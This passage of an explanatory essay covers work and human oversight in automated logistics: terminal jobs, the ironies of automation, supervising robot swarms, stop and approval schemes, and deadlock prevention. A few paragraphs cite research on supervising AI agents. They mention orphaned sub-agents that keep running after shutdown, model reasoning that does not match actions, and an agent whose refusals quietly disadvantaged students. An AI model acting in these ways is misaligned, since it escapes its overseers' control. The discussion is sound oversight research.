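Work of this kind can also disappear. In the same report, Doris Blutner describes an air-cargo company, which she calls KATO, whose dispatcher had to account to customs for every shipment by comparing the lists of arriving and departing shipments. The lists were in programs that couldn't exchange data, and both contained scanning and typing errors. The dispatcher could have transferred the files directly to the customs program, but then he couldn't have corrected them. So he copied everything into Excel and wrote a small tool that highlighted the mismatches in colour. His colleagues at other sites had the same problem and built different tools.

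That was in June 2005. By October, customs had a new program that worked well with the company's and did the comparison itself, so nobody needed the tools any more. Blutner takes the case as proof that people can turn information into new knowledge and so become active players in a logistics system. The dispatcher did this, but he was filling a gap between two programs that better software closed within months. Some of the problem solving that researchers find in automated workplaces may be just as temporary. The process controllers' work at Altenwerder looks more likely to last, since new traffic patterns can always produce new jams.

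### The floor worker

Forklift and terminal tractor drivers make many small decisions in a shift, such as which way to go, whom to let pass and whether a load looks safe. Driverless vehicles take over most of these decisions. People are often left with the tasks that were too awkward to automate. At Altenwerder, for example, platform workers fit the twistlocks.

A 2008 study for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, which Hirsch-Kreinsen summarises, predicted the same for factories. If production equipment can order its own materials, the workers who used to order them no longer make that decision and intervene only in exceptional cases. The study called the remaining skilled production work a residual category, which included difficult maintenance, setting up machines, and feeding in materials by hand.

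When Windelband and colleagues investigated work with networked logistics systems in 2011, the effect on jobs evidently depended on the company rather than the technology. Some companies used the systems to simplify jobs, so that they could hire cheap, low-skilled staff and train them quickly. These workers had very little discretion because the system's instructions were strict. Other companies used the same kind of technology to widen people's tasks, and relied on well-trained staff who understood the process and could enter data without mistakes.

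Logistics researchers tend to be more optimistic. Dregger, Schmidt and Hülsmann, in a chapter of *Logistikarbeit in der digitalen Wertschöpfung* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, 2018), expect the worker to become an "innovator and problem solver" who guides increasingly autonomous machines. They also expect physical strain to keep falling and mental strain to replace it. Both are forecasts, and testing the second would require injury and sickness records from before and after automation. The researchers doubt whether everyone in simple logistics jobs is qualified for the new work, and they leave open whether those jobs will survive. Logistics employed about 548,000 people in North Rhine-Westphalia alone, nearly 9 per cent of the state's employees.

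### The technician and the ironies of automation

Technicians learn a conventional machine by running it, adjusting it and making mistakes. Haertel cites research by Bauer and colleagues, who observed experienced workers with a "feeling" for their equipment that let them suspect a fault before any instrument showed it, and often prevent it. In an automated system, a technician is more likely to start with a message on a screen, possibly in a control room some distance from the machine, and has to decide whether the message is right before deciding what to repair.

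The equipment may also fail less often. Port Strategy describes Altenwerder's battery-powered vehicles as less prone to faults and easier to service than the diesel ones, since they have no engine or generator. This helps the terminal but gives the technicians fewer faults to learn from.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the cases they can specify in advance, which leaves people with those that nobody foresaw or knew how to solve. These cases are rare and usually hard. People need skill and experience to deal with them, but they can't build up either while the system is running smoothly, so they get less practice as the automation improves.

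Process controllers can quickly lose practice at handling breakdowns when vehicles improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a terminal has one breakdown a day that needs a controller, and ten controllers share the shifts. Each handles about 36 breakdowns a year. If better vehicles reduce the breakdowns to one a month, each controller handles about one a year, and a new recruit may go many months before seeing any. The terminal loses far fewer hours to breakdowns overall, but each breakdown may last longer.

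Besides losing skill, people who only watch a system become less alert, lose track of what it is doing and trust it too much. Haertel reports several studies in which people became less reliable as the system became more reliable. Artificial faults can help keep operators alert, but developers understandably dislike building faults into their own product. Haertel prefers to have operators assess the state of the system from time to time. This works only if operators can see what the system is doing and still have something to judge.

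Bainbridge's argument applied only partly to the Altenwerder operators in 2005, because late containers and odd cargo constantly gave the waterside operators something to fix. Small disturbances are frequent in logistics, and they keep people in practice in a way that a smoothly running chemical plant might not. The process controllers' cases were rarer and fit Bainbridge's description better, yet the controllers quickly solved the jam at the quay cranes. Interviews from a single year can't show whether people who had only ever worked in a control room would have done as well.

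Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić (2019), in *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit*, think the ironies apply to autonomous systems in particular. In their summary of the research, workers are too far removed from the process to build reliable knowledge of it and can't follow how an autonomous system reaches its decisions, which limits their chances of intervening. But they also note that the digital systems companies actually use have very limited autonomy. The irony is therefore a well-supported warning about highly automated work in general, but still largely a prediction for objects that negotiate among themselves.

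### A few experts, or a swarm?

German industrial sociologists have two very different pictures of where this leads. Hirsch-Kreinsen's 2014 article describes both as ends of a range, and he expects companies to spread out between them, although people sometimes attribute the optimistic picture to him. The article reviews earlier research, much of it from before these systems existed.

Hirsch-Kreinsen calls one end of the range the polarised organisation. A small number of workers do simple, standardised monitoring with little or no discretion. Above them, a growing group of highly qualified specialists deals with disturbances and takes over some production management, while the number of skilled jobs between the two groups shrinks.

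The swarm organisation is at the other end. Automation has removed nearly all the simple jobs, and the remaining workers are highly qualified, treat one another as equals and have no fixed tasks. When something goes wrong, they organise themselves around the problem, within goals and basic rules that management sets. In effect, they form the kind of heterarchy that the Bremen researchers wanted for parcels and machines.

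There is some evidence that groups of people can work like this. Gene Rochlin and colleagues studied an aircraft carrier, a workplace with a very strict hierarchy. They found that informal networks also formed around particular problems and caught them early. Cramer cites this as a human ability that automation could destroy.

The pattern a company gets depends partly on how it designs the system. Hirsch-Kreinsen contrasts a technology-centred approach, which automates whatever it can and leaves the remaining tasks to people, with a complementary one, which starts from what people and machines each do well. The sociologists he cites agree that only the complementary approach makes full use of the technology, because it lets workers keep learning and keeps the system controllable. That seems right, although their field may incline them towards this view, and a company that has just paid for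 the automation may disagree.

Polarisation seems the more likely outcome in logistics. Hirsch-Kreinsen points out that it resembles what many high-technology plants already do, so a company struggling with new machines doesn't also have to reorganise its workforce. Altenwerder in 2005 also looks closer to polarisation, with specialists in fixed posts in the control room and manual workers on the platform. In a later argument that Weyer discusses, Rochlin saw computer networks as moving work in the same direction. Personal computers had given individuals more freedom, but once companies connected them, head office could control the smallest steps of the work. His example was the goods-management systems of large retailers.

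Managers may not gain from decentralised control. If objects and operators organise the work themselves, they take over part of the planning, and managers have less to do. Managers may also find the system too opaque to check, and some researchers expect them to resist it for that reason.

### What decentralised decisions add

How much workers decide for themselves is independent of how much the machines do. A warehouse could let its pallets negotiate for vehicles and still tell each worker through a headset which shelf to go to next. A factory with a central schedule could let an experienced team solve its own problems.

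Most of the changes described so far result from automation in general, not from decentralised control. People also become distant from the process and lose practice when a central computer is in control, and Altenwerder used central software for its routes. The right-hand column of this table is therefore inferred from the designs in earlier sections, not based on observations of workplaces.

| Job | Effect of automation, even with a central computer | Further effect if the objects decide among themselves |
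|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Confirms or corrects assignments instead of making them | Has no assignments to confirm, and can change only the rules, limits and priorities |
| Floor worker | Does the handling that machines can't, and no longer picks routes | Can't tell from a plan whether goods are in the wrong place |
| Technician | Repairs rarer faults, often starting from a screen | May have to trace a stoppage through the choices of several objects |

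If the Altenwerder vehicles had chosen their own routes and voted on right of way, as Egemin's did, they could easily still have bunched up at the end of the quay, since each would have taken the first turning it could. A process controller could still have blocked the area, provided that every vehicle received the message. The permanent fix would have been harder, because engineers changed only one route-planning system, whereas with independent vehicles they would have had to change the rule on all 53 and then find out how it worked in traffic.

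Decentralised control also adds a new kind of decision to people's work, which Weyer found in aviation. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate evasive manoeuvres directly, without the air traffic controller on the ground. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS had advised the Russian crew to climb, while the controller had told them to descend. The controller and the crew had 50 seconds to resolve the conflict, and nothing automatically informed the controller of what TCAS had advised.

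Weyer acknowledges that human error and sloppy organisation contributed, but he puts much of the blame on the combination of two systems with opposite principles. American practice was to obey TCAS and ignore the controller, while Russian practice was to put the controller's instructions first, because TCAS couldn't detect aircraft that didn't carry it. Automation had brought back the need for human decisions and left pilots less certain than before, because they now had to judge which system to trust as well as whether another aircraft was on a collision course.

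Hybrid control in a factory can put a worker in a similar position, though usually with more time and less at stake. After a breakdown, the central schedule may still assign the pump housings to machine 2 while their own agent has booked machine 3. The worker moving them has to choose between the two. The company can spare the worker this choice by deciding in advance which instruction applies after a breakdown and making sure everyone on the floor, including the night shift and temporary staff, knows the rule.

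## Can an operator supervise and stop a system that coordinates itself?

An operator can supervise a system that coordinates itself by setting its rules and watching its overall results, and can stop it if engineers have built a stop that reaches every object. The operator usually can't check the objects' decisions one by one, because there are too many decisions and no plan to check them against.

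### Supervision without a plan

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the theory of supervisory control for people who oversee an automatic process instead of running it by hand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper on supervising AI agents. Sheridan's supervisor has five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening when necessary and learning from the result.

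In a factory with a central schedule, all five functions depend on that schedule. A planner draws it up, loads it into the computer, checks the floor against it, corrects it when a spindle fails and makes a better one the next day. If the objects decide for themselves, planning means writing rules and limits. Teaching means getting the same rules to every object, and a vehicle that misses an update keeps following the old ones. The operator has no obvious place to intervene, because the agreement to mill the pump housings is between the batch's agent and machine 2. Learning depends on records that may be spread over dozens of machines or already lost.

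Monitoring is weakened most when operators have no schedule to compare with what happens on the floor. It was already the weakest function, partly because, as Baum and colleagues point out, people get used to anomalies.

Sheridan also devised a ten-point scale of automation, like the one applied to the haulage software, with full automation at level 10. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) surveys how people control large groups of robots that coordinate by local rules, and places such systems at level 7 or higher. At level 7, the machine acts first and informs the person afterwards. Acting first is harmless if the person can still reverse the action, but otherwise informing them is useless.

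### How many machines can one person look after?

Engineers estimate the fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

Machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each vehicle can run for ten minutes before it needs 30 seconds of help, an operator can help twenty others during those ten minutes, so one person can look after 21 vehicles.

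Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising several unmanned aircraft, also counted the time a vehicle spends waiting, for example while the operator notices the problem and works out what has happened. If this adds 30 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls from 21 to 11 (600 / 60 + 1). A clearer screen that cut the wait to 10 seconds would raise it to 16.

Making the vehicles more independent also raises the fan-out, so one operator can cover more of them, but each intervention does less good. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that a highly autonomous robot loses little performance when a person neglects it, and also gains less when the person attends to it.

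The formula also works only if calls for help are evenly spaced. With 21 vehicles, the operator has no spare time. If all 21 call at once, the last one waits ten minutes and the average wait is five, so the fleet loses 105 vehicle-minutes. A company that wants no vehicle to wait more than two minutes even then can assign each operator at most five vehicles.

Unrelated breakdowns seldom produce 21 calls at once, but coordination can. If one vehicle stalls on a crossing it has reserved, the vehicles behind it can't get permission to cross, and each may report that it is stuck. Vehicles with the same software also respond in the same way to the same unexpected situation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when many AI agents come from one specification, a single flaw can cause failures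 across all of them.

Coordination can also delay calls to the operator until they all arrive at once. When one mill fails, the others take over its work and the operator is not needed. When a second fails, the rest may still cope. The operator may receive no calls until the spare capacity has run out, and then receive them from every order in the building.

Kolling and colleagues describe how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, effort grows in proportion to their number, and fan-out is a special case of this. If the robots coordinate reliably, effort stays the same however many there are, because one action, such as drawing a search area on a map, can command them all. But if the operator has to manage the dependencies between robots, effort grows faster than the fleet. For example, tripling a fleet from seven vehicles to 21 increases the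 number of pairs tenfold, from 21 to 210.

When coordination fails in a self-coordinating warehouse, supervision can switch from constant effort to this steep growth within a minute. A company that staffed for normal operation will then have too few people. The best case is that the 21 calls have one cause. Clearing the stalled vehicle from the crossing may then resolve all of them in 30 seconds, but only if the screen groups the calls by cause. An operator who sees only a list of 21 stuck vehicles may start with the first one listed instead of the one blocking the others.

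### Experiments with robot swarms

Most experiments on how people control self-coordinating machines use robot swarms, usually simulated ones. The tasks are very different from warehouse work, but an operator of autonomous logistics would also have to give commands to a group whose members must then agree among themselves.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around an open area of 100 by 100 metres with 40 coloured targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together.

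When a participant ordered a new direction, each robot followed it with a random error. To correct this, each robot averaged its direction every two seconds with those of the neighbours it could sense, up to four metres away. Each participant did the task without delay, with a ten-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display that projected where the robots were heading.

| | Targets found | Commands given | Cohesion of the swarm |
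|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with projection | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

The delay reduced the number of targets found, and the projection made up most of the loss. But participants who had to wait for a command to take effect gave over a third fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Each new direction brings back the random errors. If it comes before the robots have agreed on the previous one, they can drift out of one another's range and stop averaging.

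Walker and colleagues call this "neglect benevolence", meaning that it can help to leave a swarm alone for a while after a command. Participants could also give a second type of command, which made the robots space themselves evenly. When they used it early and often, the swarm covered more ground, but its direction differed more from the one ordered.

These results show that early commands can damage cohesion and accuracy. They are weaker evidence that early commands damage the final result, because the delayed swarms were more cohesive but found fewer targets. Participants who often used the spacing command also found about as many targets as those who rarely used it.

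*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli and Luo, 2014) later proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematically simple, linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, 2015) tested whether people can find that moment themselves. Participants watched a swarm form one shape and chose when to order a second, aiming to have it completed as soon as possible. Ordering it immediately was not always best. Participants learned to come close to the best moment, and displays that showed how far the robots had agreed could improve their timing.

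An operator could make the same mistake in a factory that uses the pheromone method, in which parts choose machines by the recorded times of earlier parts. Suppose machine 1 is overloaded, but parts keep arriving because its recorded times are still short. The operator adds a penalty to those times. As the delayed parts finish, their longer times are recorded too. Parts then avoid machine 1 because of both the penalty and the longer times, and it may stand idle until somebody removes the penalty.

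People can learn to predict a swarm to some extent. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, participants had to choose whether robots should spread out or gather to cover as much of an area as possible. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent. The participants had only two options, so guessing would have given 50 per cent.

A human operator does not always help. In a foraging experiment by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), reported in *Human Swarm Interaction*, simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open spaces, but the operators adapted better to spaces with obstacles. In a small study of robots searching for radiation sources, cited in Kolling and colleagues' survey, swarms with an operator did significantly better than fully autonomous ones. It seems sensible for people to leave a coordinated fleet alone on a clear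 floor and concentrate on situations that its rules handle badly.

Operators may not need much detail to steer a group. Another study in the survey compared people who saw every robot's position with people who saw only the swarm's centre and average direction, and found no significant difference in performance. This is encouraging for supervisors who watch totals such as queue length and lateness, but it doesn't help them find a single pallet that keeps circling.

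In the experiments in *From One to Many* (2024), participants' mental load rose with the number of active robots, especially in the longest sessions. Their "flow", the feeling of being absorbed in a task, also rose with the number of robots. A company that only asks its operators whether the work is engaging could therefore miss that they are overloaded.

The sessions were also short, including runs of one and five minutes. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), a study of how people perceive robot teams, 16 participants each controlled one robot while the system ran the others, and rounds lasted at most 60 seconds. Neither experiment resembles hours of monitoring on an uneventful night shift. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca still describes meaningful human control over swarms as a significant challenge and calls for more research on remote control and on poor communications.

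### Ways to intervene

Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to control a swarm: choosing its behaviour, changing a parameter, altering its surroundings, and steering selected members. Operators of logistics systems have similar options, and can also approve decisions or halt part of the site. The speeds and costs in this table are inferred from how such systems work, not measured.

| Intervention | What the operator must know | How fast it acts | What it costs |
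|---|---|---|---|
| Change a goal or price | How the objects weigh it against other factors | At each object's next choice, so the full effect may take hours | Changes for orders that were doing well |
| Forbid a zone | Where the trouble is and which other routes exist | When vehicles receive the message, though those inside must still get out | Longer routes and perhaps a jam elsewhere |
| Command one object | What it is carrying and what others expect of it | Seconds | The operator's time, and new plans for other objects |
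| Approve a class of decisions | The range of cases in the class, including the worst | No delay for cases within the class | One misjudged class lets many bad decisions through |
| Halt a zone | What is inside and what is about to enter | Seconds for movement, longer for bookings | Queues at the boundary |
| Halt everything | Only that continuing is worse than stopping | Seconds for movement, longer for bookings | All output, plus a difficult restart |

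Changing a price can have abrupt effects, even though it seems the gentlest option. In the earlier example, the housings would take an estimated 7 hours at machine 1, 6 at machine 2 and 6.5 at machine 3. If an operator adds a 15-minute penalty to keep work away from machine 2, the housings still go there, because its total of 6.25 hours is still the lowest. A 45-minute penalty sends them to machine 3, but it also applies to every later order until somebody removes it, including orders that only machine 2 can finish on time. To choose a useful penalty, the operator therefore has to know the other machines' totals, which change all day.

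Forbidding a zone is easier to understand, and the process controllers at Altenwerder used it successfully against the jam at the quay cranes. Kolling and colleagues classify this as environmental influence, because the robots keep their rules and only their surroundings change. This method isn't always the easiest to use. Untrained people controlling a simulated swarm did worse when they placed beacons that triggered behaviour in nearby robots than when they selected the same behaviours directly. With a beacon, the operator has to predict which robots will pass it. A forbidden zone similarly affects any vehicles that come by, and it can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone.

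A command to one object is precise, but it conflicts with agreements the object has already made. If an operator sends a vehicle to the loading dock, the job it had accepted needs another vehicle. In Smith's contract net protocol, only the agent that awarded a contract can cancel it, so the operator's software must be able to act on that agent's behalf. Otherwise the old job may stay assigned to a vehicle that isn't coming.

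An operator can also steer a group by steering one member. In swarm experiments, a person drives a "leader" robot and the others follow. Kolling and colleagues report that operators had better control when the other robots could recognise the leader than when it influenced them only as an ordinary neighbour, but that the ordinary-neighbour method worked better when sensing errors were severe. For a warehouse, this suggests clearly marking an operator's commands so that other vehicles don't treat the redirected vehicle as an ordinary one on an unusual route.

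Operators probably need several of these tools. In one study from the survey, operators could let robots spread out by themselves or direct selected groups from point to point, and they did best when they combined the two.

### Stopping the vehicles and stopping the negotiation

A driverless vehicle normally has a protective stop. If its scanner detects a person in its path, or somebody presses the emergency stop button, the vehicle's own safety system brakes it. This stop doesn't depend on a plan, a network or other vehicles, and it should remain independent when an AI model controls the vehicle. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists emergency stops that don't depend on the model among the requirements for equipment that AI agents operate.

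However, a protective stop halts only a vehicle's movement. If a vehicle with right-of-way rules like Egemin's brakes halfway across a crossing, it may still hold its reservation for that piece of floor and so reject every other vehicle's request to cross. The drill still keeps a place for the housings on board, and the batch's agent may keep collecting offers for the washing. Pressing the red button on all 21 vehicles would leave their agreements in force, and software would continue to make new ones.

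An orderly halt also has to end the negotiation, which takes several steps:

1. Agents stop announcing new work and accept no more contracts.
2. Vehicles finish their current movement or drive to a place where they block nobody. Machines finish any operation that would ruin the part if they broke it off.
3. Each agent cancels or suspends its contracts and passes the instruction to its subcontractors, which confirm that they have stopped.
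4. The system records where every load is and which bookings remain, so that it can restart from a known state.

The orderly halt could take minutes and relies on communication that may itself be faulty, so a vehicle about to hit someone must be stopped with the brake. A supervisor who finds an error in the bidding rule needs the orderly halt, because the brake would leave the bad contracts in place.

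The confirmations matter because an instruction can fail to reach the agents further down. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it started continue to run, unnoticed. They write about agents based on language models, but factory contracts can produce the same problem. Suppose the batch's agent has awarded the milling to machine 2, and machine 2 has assigned a vehicle to fetch a tool. If an operator shuts down the batch's agent and nothing tells machine 2, the vehicle will still deliver a tool for work that is no longer needed.

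Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically from each agent to those below it. They also suggest time limits after which orphaned agents stop by themselves, and caps on how many agents can run at once. A factory needs to set its time limits carefully. If every booking expires after ten minutes without renewal, forgotten bookings do little harm, but an eleven-minute radio failure also cancels all the valid ones.

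If the agents run on the vehicles rather than on a single server, a stop command must reach every vehicle. If only 20 of 21 vehicles confirm the stop, the operator has to assume the last one is still moving and either send someone to check or cut power to the area.

Restarting can undo the benefits of a clean halt. If all orders restart at the same moment and query the same machines, many will choose the same shortest queue. It is sensible to release them in small groups, but then a person or a central system has to decide for a few minutes which orders go first.

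### Approval, veto or rules in advance

An operating company could require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. If 21 vehicles each make one decision a minute, they make 1,260 an hour. At 30 seconds per decision, checking them takes ten and a half hours of work for every hour of operation. The company would need eleven people to do this, and they might as well assign the jobs by hand.

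One person could cope if only one decision in twenty needed approval. That would leave 63 an hour, or about half an hour's work. Reid and colleagues recommend sorting decisions by risk, so that software handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects. They also recommend a maximum workload per reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

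Slowing down is the useful part of this advice, because otherwise reviewers usually speed up and, like an overloaded dispatcher, stop reading what they approve. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who approves 60 decisions an hour but misses most of the planted errors isn't providing oversight, even if the approval records look good. These recommendations draw on research into automation but come from a framework for office and business software, so a warehouse would still have to test them.

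The request must also come early enough. Zhu and Cai observe that approval prompts can be too frequent, too technical or too late to affect the real decision. If a system asks only after an irreversible action, they write, "the interaction is notification rather than control". A dispatcher who is told that the housings have left on the wrong truck can no longer approve or refuse the shipment.

In a factory, a decision often becomes irreversible only some time after it is made. After the agents for the housings choose machine 2, the housings can still go elsewhere until the first cut into the castings. A company can therefore let the agents choose freely and have them ask the operator for approval just before the cut, when there are far fewer requests and the operator can see the actual part. But reversing a choice gets more expensive the longer the operator waits, because other orders are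 planned around it. If a choice would be expensive to reverse, the agents should ask for approval before other orders start to depend on it.

With a veto, the system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. Routine work then needs no clicks, but silence can mean that the supervisor agreed, didn't understand or was looking at another screen. If each of the 1,260 hourly decisions stays open to objection for 30 seconds, about ten are open at any moment, and the supervisor would have to read all ten to find a bad one. The window also delays every action by 30 seconds, whether or not anybody is watching. A veto suits decisions that are few and slow, such as closing an aisle for the afternoon.

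Besides handling the volume, reviewers have to understand what they see. Reid and colleagues point out that each agent's actions can be readable even when nobody can follow the system as a whole, because the reasons for an outcome are spread over many exchanges. They recommend that agents pass work to one another in a fixed, readable form that includes the task, the sender and the recipient, and that supervisors get a diagram showing which agents are exchanging information. The bids in a contract net already have much of this form. Without it, agents with language models, like those in the KTH design, might exchange free text, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does.

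A company can test whether its records are readable by giving reviewers the records of a finished job and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. If an experienced operator needs an hour to explain why one batch went to machine 3, nobody will be able to explain a jam of 21 vehicles while it is happening.

Baum and colleagues argue that people should do more of their supervision before the agents act. In their proposal, the person responsible for the system writes down its purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a person. Afterwards, that person inspects what happened and revises the document. This approach, which they call anticipatory oversight, shifts effort from monitoring to Sheridan's other functions of planning, teaching and learning.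 People still intervene in the cases that the system must hand to them.

Their main example is a software secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the head of the group would never have wanted that. Approving each refusal individually wouldn't have revealed the pattern. A factory could similarly put a small customer's housings behind every rush order, each time for a defensible reason. To prevent this, somebody has to decide beforehand how often the factory may put one customer's orders behind others.

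This is the most realistic approach for a large fleet, though Baum and colleagues support it with philosophical argument, not trials. Its weakness is that people have to foresee what matters, so the rules for handing decisions back to them need the most care. Suppose each order alerts a person when its predicted delay exceeds 30 minutes. If a fault makes forty orders 20 minutes late each, the delays total over 13 hours, but nobody is alerted. A second threshold for total delay would catch this, but some part of the system would then have to collect figures from every order, even if it could not control them.

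## What goes wrong when no part sees the whole, and how is it contained?

Objects that decide from partial information can block one another, crowd the same machine or act on contradictory data, even when each follows its rules. Engineers have remedies for most of these failures, and many of the remedies restore some of the overall view that decentralisation removed, usually through a shared record or a small central check.

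### Deadlock at a crossing

Four vehicles arrive together at the crossing of two two-way aisles, one from each side. The crossing is divided into four squares, and traffic keeps right, so a vehicle going straight needs two squares, one after the other. The vehicles follow sensible rules that forbid them to enter an occupied square or reverse. All four find their first square free, so they all enter.

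| Vehicle heading | Square it occupies | Square it needs next | Vehicle in that square |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | South-east | North-east | The one heading west |
| West | North-east | North-west | The one heading south |
| South | North-west | South-west | The one heading east |
| East | South-west | South-east | The one heading north |

In a deadlock, none of the robots involved can move, and waiting won't help. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) explains deadlocks with four conditions that Coffman and colleagues published for computers in 1971. The conditions are that only one user can have a resource at a time, users keep what they have while they wait for more, nobody can take a resource away from them, and the users wait for each other in a circle. A deadlock needs all four, so engineers can prevent it by removing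 any one.

Müller illustrates the main strategies for handling deadlocks with narrow aisles that two robots approach from opposite ends. With prevention, each aisle has a fixed direction, so the robots can't meet head-on but may have to make detours. With avoidance, the aisles stay two-way, but only one robot may enter at a time. With detection and recovery, the robots may meet, and one then backs out. A company can also do nothing and let the maintenance team restart stuck vehicles, which engineers call the ostrich algorithm. This is reasonable if deadlocks are rare and somebody notices them quickly.

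Avoidance at the crossing usually works by reservation. A vehicle has to reserve both squares it needs before it enters, so it never occupies one while waiting for the other. The northbound and southbound vehicles need different squares, so they can cross together while the other two wait. Egemin's vehicles followed the same principle when they voted on a whole stretch of floor. This leaves some space unused, because the second square stays empty while the vehicle is still on the first.

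Priority determines which vehicle gets a reservation when several request one at once. It doesn't help once all four are inside, since even the most urgent vehicle can't drive through the one in front. It can also leave a low-priority vehicle waiting as long as urgent traffic keeps coming. Raising a vehicle's priority after each refusal prevents this, as the switches on DaimlerChrysler's cylinder-head line did after each detour.

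### Rings of full aisles

Reservations keep a crossing clear, but they can't prevent a larger deadlock around a block of shelves. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies floors with one-way aisles, where each segment between two crossings has room for a few vehicles. Suppose four segments surround a block, each with room for two vehicles. If all four segments are full and the front vehicle on each needs to turn into the next, none of the vehicles can move, even though the crossings are empty. Ordinary congestion clears when demand falls, but this deadlock lasts until somebody changes a route or removes a vehicle.

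Giving priority to vehicles already on a roundabout, as drivers do on the road, can cause the same problem. When Lin and colleagues applied this rule on a simulated floor with a roundabout, every run ended in deadlock because vehicles whose exits were full stayed on the roundabout until they had filled it.

Their remedy separates planning from permission. Any planning program can propose routes and an order of passage, but a second program, the guard, must approve each move. If the move would take the last free place on a segment, the guard looks up which segment the front vehicle there has to enter next. If that segment is also full, the guard repeats the check for its front vehicle, and so on. The guard refuses the move if the chain leads back to its start through full segments only, and allows it if the chain reaches a free place or an exit. The ring around the block can therefore hold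 seven vehicles but not an eighth, and traffic keeps moving because there is always one gap for a vehicle to move into.

Lin and colleagues ran three planning programs on eight simulated floors, with and without this system. The programs deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs without the system and never with it. One of them was PIBT, the decentralised rule from the warehouse comparison, which deadlocked in 37 of its 42 runs without the system. PIBT wasn't the only cause, though, because the vehicles in those runs had to keep to the order it had proposed even when one of them was late.

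Making vehicles cross in a fixed order can stop traffic even when there is plenty of room. In one run, a late vehicle kept its place in the planned order at a crossing, so the vehicles due after it waited, and then those behind them. After 248 seconds, all 72 vehicles were standing still. A monitor that counted free places would have missed this, because such a standstill can occur without any segment being full. OpenRing therefore lets the planned order lapse after a few seconds.

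The guarantee requires every segment to have room for at least two vehicles, and the model doesn't cover single lanes that vehicles use in both directions. The guarantee also applies to the traffic as a whole, so one vehicle may still wait indefinitely while others pass. It reduces capacity too, because a vehicle may enter a crossing only if a place is certain to be free on the other side. If vehicles can stop anywhere without warning, the most traffic a segment can carry is its number of places divided by the time it takes to drive along it. A segment with two places that takes ten seconds to drive can carry at most 12 vehicles a minute, however good the planner. All the evidence comes from simulation.

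For each decision, the guard reads only one chain of segments, but it runs on a central coordinator that keeps a count for every segment. Lin and colleagues leave a version without the coordinator for later work. The planner, however, can fail without stopping traffic. When they switched it off a third of the way through one run, traffic continued at 29 vehicles a minute instead of 31. The coordinator helps human oversight because it gives the operator a single record of where each vehicle has permission to be.

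Robots can also learn to avoid deadlocks by trial and error. Müller trained groups of simulated robots, which in some tests shared information during training but made separate decisions afterwards. The learned behaviour did better than fixed rules on complex, crowded floors. On simpler floors, or where there was plenty of space, the fixed rules were competitive and needed less computing. Unlike the guard, learned behaviour of this kind comes without a proof, so an operating company can only test it and hope the tests covered the situations that matter.

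### Oscillation

Müller contrasts deadlock, in which nothing moves, with livelock, in which objects stay active but make no progress. For example, two storage machines that need the same shelf might both retreat to let the other pass, return at the same moment and retreat again. Egemin's vehicles waited a random time after a refusal, which makes it unlikely that two of them repeat the same moves for long.

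Oscillation is a recurring pattern, and a remedy for deadlock can even cause it. Jäger and Nebel, whose work Müller cites, found that reversing which robot waits for which can clear one deadlock but create a second, and that clearing the second can bring back the first.

Oscillation can arise in a factory when many objects read the same queue lengths. Suppose two drills each finish 10 parts an hour, 20 parts arrive every hour, and the drills publish their queue lengths only on the hour. The table compares a rule that sends every part to the shorter queue with one that sends only 60 per cent there.

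| | All join the shorter queue: drill A | All join the shorter queue: drill B | 60 per cent join it: drill A | 60 per cent join it: drill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 9:00 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 10:00 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 11:00 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

Under the first rule, the queues never stop oscillating. Both drills are always busy, so the output figures look normal, but a part that joins the queue for drill B just before nine waits about an hour and three-quarters while the queue for drill A is almost empty. Under the second rule, the queues are equal after an hour, and the parts then divide evenly between the drills.

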